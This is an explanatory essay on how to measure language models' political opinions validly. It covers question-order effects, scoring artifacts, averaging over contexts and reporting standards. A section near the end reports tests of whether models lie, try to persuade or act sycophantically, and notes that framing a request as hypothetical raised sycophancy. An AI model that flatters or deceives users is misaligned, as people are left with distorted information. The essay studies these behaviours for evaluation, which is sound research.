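Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements agree. Validity is the extent to which they measure what the researcher claims they measure.

Suppose a researcher asks a model about ten left-wing proposals. The model says "yes" to the same eight on every run, so the researcher concludes that it leans left. A colleague then asks about the opposite of each proposal, and the model again says "yes" to eight. It has now endorsed both sides of at least six issues. The original score was repeatable, but it mostly measured the model's readiness to say "yes", and more reruns would not have revealed this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks, that reliability is necessary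 but not sufficient.

One way to check a score's validity is to compare it with other measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements. Measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). Models whose essays favour redistribution should therefore give a higher probability of "yes" when asked whether they support it, but models that say "yes" more often to trivia questions should not.

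A score can also be valid for describing a group but not for predicting its members' individual answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave fourteen models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them predict each person's answers to a workplace survey. The models returned a probability for every point on the answer scale. When averaged over the employees, these probabilities matched the real distribution of answers much better than rounded answers did. But they predicted each person's own answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

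### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that yes/no answers are no evidence of an opinion at all:

1. An opinion does not change when something irrelevant in the prompt changes.
2. The order of the examples is irrelevant to the target question.
3. Reordering the examples changes the model's answers.
4. Therefore the answers do not express an opinion.

Each premise is partly right, but the conclusion is too strong.

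### People's answers also depend on order

Human opinions do not meet the standard in the first premise. In the 1997 Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, the order of the questions changed both politicians' ratings. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the full combinations of answers. The table shows percentages of the respondents who answered "yes" or "no" to both questions:

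| Is he honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 48.99 | 56.25 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 4.47 | 2.55 |
| Yes to Gore only | 17.67 | 19.91 |
| No to both | 28.86 | 21.30 |

When the question about Gore came first, about 7 percentage points more people said "yes" for both politicians and about 8 points fewer said "no" for both. But the share who answered differently for the two hardly changed, at 22.14 percent (4.47 + 17.67) with Clinton first and 22.46 percent (2.55 + 19.91) with Gore first.

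The QQ equality (short for "quantum question") predicts that this share will be the same in both orders. For any two yes/no questions A and B:

q = P(the two answers differ, A asked first) − P(the two answers differ, B asked first) = 0

In the Clinton and Gore poll, q was −0.003. Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but does not assume that the brain is a quantum computer. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, report that the equality held well across 70 national surveys in the United States. But many of these surveys asked the same questions. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) lists the questions from these surveys and two laboratory experiments, and 41 of the 72 data sets use one of two pairs of questions, either about the president and the state of the country or about the two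 parties' leaders in Congress.

The equality failed in a poll about two baseball players barred from the Hall of Fame, where q was 0.15. Wang and Busemeyer expected this because the interviewers gave background information before each question, and the equality assumes that only the earlier question changes the context.

Kang proves that the same regularity holds if people sometimes repeat their first answer, equally often in both orders, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. Suppose 50 percent would say "yes" to A and 70 percent to B when each comes first, and people repeat their first answer 20 percent of the time. Then "yes" to B falls from 70 to 66 percent when B comes second, and "yes" to A rises from 50 to 54 percent when A comes second. The two answers differ 40 percent of the time in either order. *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences*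 (2013) had also argued that the regularity requires no quantum ideas.

Few people would conclude from the Gallup poll that Americans had no opinion of Clinton. Many psychologists think people partly construct an attitude when asked for it. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) cites two field experiments in which order effects on policy opinions shrank as the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections approached. This may be because people had thought more about the issues by then. If so, order sensitivity indicates how settled an opinion is, and the first premise should be only that a settled opinion stays the same under most irrelevant changes.

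Models may be further from that standard than people are. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), the order of presentation explained 12 percent of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments that remained after accounting for other factors, and 27 percent in GPT-4o's. In the matching human experiment, it explained 0.2 percent, which was not significant. Part of the gap may arise because one model's repeated answers tend to vary less than different people's answers, so a shift of the same size makes up a larger share of the variation.

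*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found significant order effects in four models on questions about affordable housing near or far from people's homes. When the order changed, one estimate of the effect of distance shifted by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model. For people, it shifted by 0.04, which was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from about −0.17 to 0.24, so people could be as sensitive to order as the two models that shifted least.

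### Testing a model against the human pattern

In July 2026, Kang tested whether the order effects of Qwen3-4B-Instruct satisfy the QQ equality. Ten of the eighteen question pairs came from older surveys, three were versions of those pairs with different names, and five were new. For each pair, Kang set the first answer to "yes" and then to "no", measured the second answer each time, and weighted the results by the probability of each first answer.

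Five pairs satisfied the equality to within 0.02, and thirteen violated it. This is weak evidence about whether the model resembles people, because the model was near-certain of its answers on 17 of the pairs. If a respondent is certain of every answer, the two answers in a given order either always differ or never differ, so q can only be −1, 0 or +1. The polls surveyed hundreds of people with different views, so their results are not comparable with those of a single near-certain model.

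The model could satisfy the equality even when the order of the questions changed its answers. For one pair, it said "yes" to both questions 39 percent of the time in one order and never in the other. It still satisfied the equality because its two answers always matched each other.

On thirteen pairs the model answered with the letters A and B, and Kang ran each pair with both assignments of the letters. Swapping the letters also changed the verdict for four of these pairs. For a pair from 1997, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average, +0.18, is far from both scores.

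All of Kang's technical checks passed. "A" and "B" held almost all the probability, and sampled answers matched the calculated probabilities. The measurement was reliable in this sense, but it still couldn't support a comparison with human survey percentages. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent didn't help much, since seven of eight pairs remained near-certain. Kang recommends checking how spread out the probabilities are before treating them as a distribution of survey answers.

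### When the examples describe someone else

The second premise is mostly right about order but wrong about the examples themselves. If the examples are one politician's answers, the model can infer from them whom to imitate, and Llama 405B predicted the Swiss politicians' answers well from such examples. Replacing a left-wing politician's answers with a right-wing politician's should therefore change the prediction, but reordering the same answers should not, unless the order shows that the politician changed their mind.

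When a model is imitating a politician and its answer changes when the examples are reordered, the change is an error in predicting that politician. It is weak evidence about whether the model has a stance of its own. The sceptic's argument is stronger when the examples are unrelated to politics or have random answers, because then the model has no one to imitate.

### How much of the change comes from scoring

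Reordering clearly changes yes-probabilities, but a change in a score can come from how researchers read the answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They scored the answers first with conventional methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and then with another language model that judged whether each written answer was correct.

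On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates when answers were scored by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, but twelve results with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the intended range is probably 1.7.) Using the judge also made the ranking of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

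This is a good reason to distrust order effects that appear only in first-token probabilities. It does not dispose of the third premise, though:

- Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format, not the order of examples.
- When people checked a sample of the written answers, 27 percent of the questions had a correct answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Average accuracy stayed almost constant because such changes largely cancelled out.
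- The judge compared each answer with a known correct one, which an opinion question doesn't have. A judge can still classify which side an essay takes.

Some order effects also appear in written answers. In Kim and Cho's study, putting the questions in random order nearly doubled the share of written answers that were "yes" on short-form video.

### Averages can be stable when single answers are not

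Even if all three premises held for some question, one changed answer would not show that the model has no tendency towards "yes" or "no". Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "yes" are normally distributed across example orders, with a standard deviation of 1. If they average 2.0 on one question and 0.1 on another, the model leans towards "yes" in about 98 percent of orders on the first and about 54 percent on the second. Reordering can change the answer to either question, but the model is close to undecided only on the second.

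Real models show a similar mixture of consistent and contradictory answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. They asked for an opinion on each proposition in ten slightly different ways. Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 of the propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Each model was consistent on the rest, so a sceptic would need evidence other than contradictions to dismiss those answers.

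In Kim and Cho's Korean panel, a broad conclusion held despite large changes in single items. Randomising the question order lowered the average error against the real survey from 16.8 to 14.8 points, but every reported bias kept the same direction. Gemini still overestimated the use of generative AI and paid subscriptions and underestimated the use of short-form video and streaming. A claim about the direction of these errors would therefore hold in either order, unlike a claim about the exact share of short-form viewers.

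A single answer, with the examples in one order, is poor evidence of a model's stance. A stable average across different orders is better evidence, unless it comes from a bias towards the word "yes" or "no", which averaging doesn't remove.

### Three views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about which answer should count as the model's.

On one view, the answer a model gives without examples (its zero-shot answer) shows its own tendency, and prompts should leave examples out because they bring in someone else's opinions. Röttger and colleagues give a good argument for this view, although they don't recommend relying on such answers. A base model can play many characters, but developers train chat models towards particular default behaviour, so it makes sense to ask what positions chat models take by default.

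A default that changes between equivalent questions, or exists only because the prompt forces a choice, would count against this view. Röttger and colleagues found both in models from 2023. When they showed ten models the four answer options without insisting on a choice, four models gave no valid answers, and GPT-3.5 gave one valid answer in 62. In 95 percent of the invalid replies they examined, the model said that it could not express an opinion, so its default was to decline rather than to give the answer it gave when forced. Small changes to the prompt, such as asking for the models' "perspective" or how they "perceive" a proposition, moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral each further on the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Newer models may be more consistent, but a study has to show this for the model it tests.

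**The average over stated contexts.** On another view, a model always answers in some context, because an empty conversation is a context too. A researcher should therefore name a population of contexts, sample from it and report the average, as Haller and colleagues did with the answers of Swiss politicians. Bias is then a property of a model and a set of contexts together, and order effects are variation to average over and report rather than a flaw.

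A finding based on an average over contexts would be doubtful if two equally reasonable populations of contexts gave opposite results, because it would depend on which population was chosen. The contexts also include more than the examples. Armstrong warns that order effects can differ between releases of a model and between system prompts, so an average for one release may not apply to the next. Models that behave differently can also have the same average. A model with a yes-probability of 0.50 in every context has the same average as one with a yes-probability near 0 in half of them and near 1 in the rest, but only the first is undecided throughout.

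Most people ask chatbots for essays, speeches or summaries rather than answers to survey questions, so political influence would come through that text. Röttger and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about the same 62 propositions used in their multiple-choice test. On about a third of the propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed when it chose from a list and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely, so the multiple-choice result didn't match what users would read.

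All 42 of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement. A real difference in political position should produce some reversals in each direction, so part of the gap probably comes from a tendency to agree in one format or disagree in the other. Testing each proposition alongside its opposite would help settle this. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear side, which many real users don't do.

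*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing tasks, which are closer to ordinary use, before the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), for 24,717 prompts per model. The models' stance depended on the issue and the task. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most from the others on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

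That dependence is also the main problem for this view. If a model's blog post supports a policy and its memo opposes it, testing the model in realistic use does not reveal a single stance either. In Röttger and colleagues' writing tasks, GPT-3.5 still took both sides on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. Free responses would lose their advantage if stances differed as much between common writing tasks as between survey formats, or if the judge's classifications of the texts often differed from those of human readers. In the 2024 study, the judge's classifications matched people's on at least 99 percent of a sample.

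The right measure depends on the claim. A study of political influence needs free responses, because the other two measures are at best predictors of them. Huang found that written decisions broadly tracked averaged yes/no answers, which suggests that averaged answers can predict free responses, at least for moral dilemmas. A few-shot yes/no score directly supports only a claim about the contexts the researcher sampled. To claim more, the researcher has to show that the score predicts behaviour in other contexts.

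### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy tests

The same questions arise when researchers test whether models lie, try to persuade people or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). In these tests, researchers also turn replies to a few prompts into a score and then describe the model in general terms.

In a five-day project in 2026, researchers reworded prompts from three such tests in 26 ways, from typos to changes of tone and framing, and gave them to fourteen models. The results did not support their expectations that more capable models would be steadier and that deeper changes would have larger effects. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the same prompt did. The pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though a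 few Llama models account for much of that trend.

The project was too small to rule out effects on the other two tests. It used two or three original prompts per test and ran each rewording four times. If a model is honest half the time, an estimate of that rate from four replies to one prompt has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change.

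Models scored fairly consistently when the researchers repeated a prompt, but a model could do badly on honesty and well on sycophancy. Combining such results into one "misalignment" score would make the result repeatable but hard to interpret. An honesty rate measured with a single wording has the same problem as a yes-probability measured with a single example order.

### What to report

Many studies leave out the information that readers need to judge a score. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. For a yes/no opinion score with examples, a report should include:

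- the example set: the questions, whose answers they carry, and how the researcher selected them
- the orders: how many the researcher ran, how they were drawn, and which example came last
- the answer balance: the share of "yes" in each set, and the results separately for a final "yes" and a final "no"
- the zero-shot result, with the same instruction and target question, or a note that the model gave no usable answer
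- the spread across sets, orders and wordings, in both yes-probability and log-odds, with the share of prompts on each side of 0.5 and the share where one answer has over 99 percent
- refusals and other missing answers, including the total probability of "yes" and "no", and whether answers go missing more often for some respondents than for others
- the result for the opposite question, and a sample of written answers

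Suppose a study of nuclear power uses twenty example sets and gets these average yes-probabilities:

| Prompt | "Should the country build new plants?" | "Should the country do without new plants?" |
|---|---|---|
| With examples | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Zero-shot | 0.41 | 0.45 |

With examples, the average support for new plants is (0.57 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.525, since a "no" to the opposite question counts as support. If the yes-probability has a standard deviation of 0.14 across sets, each average has a standard error of about 0.03, and the support figure is not clearly different from an even split. Without examples, support is (0.41 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.48. The examples shifted the model from favouring the word "no" to favouring the word "yes", but hardly changed its position on nuclear power. Reporting only the change from 0.41 to 0.57 would wrongly suggest that the examples moved the model from opposing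 nuclear power to supporting it.
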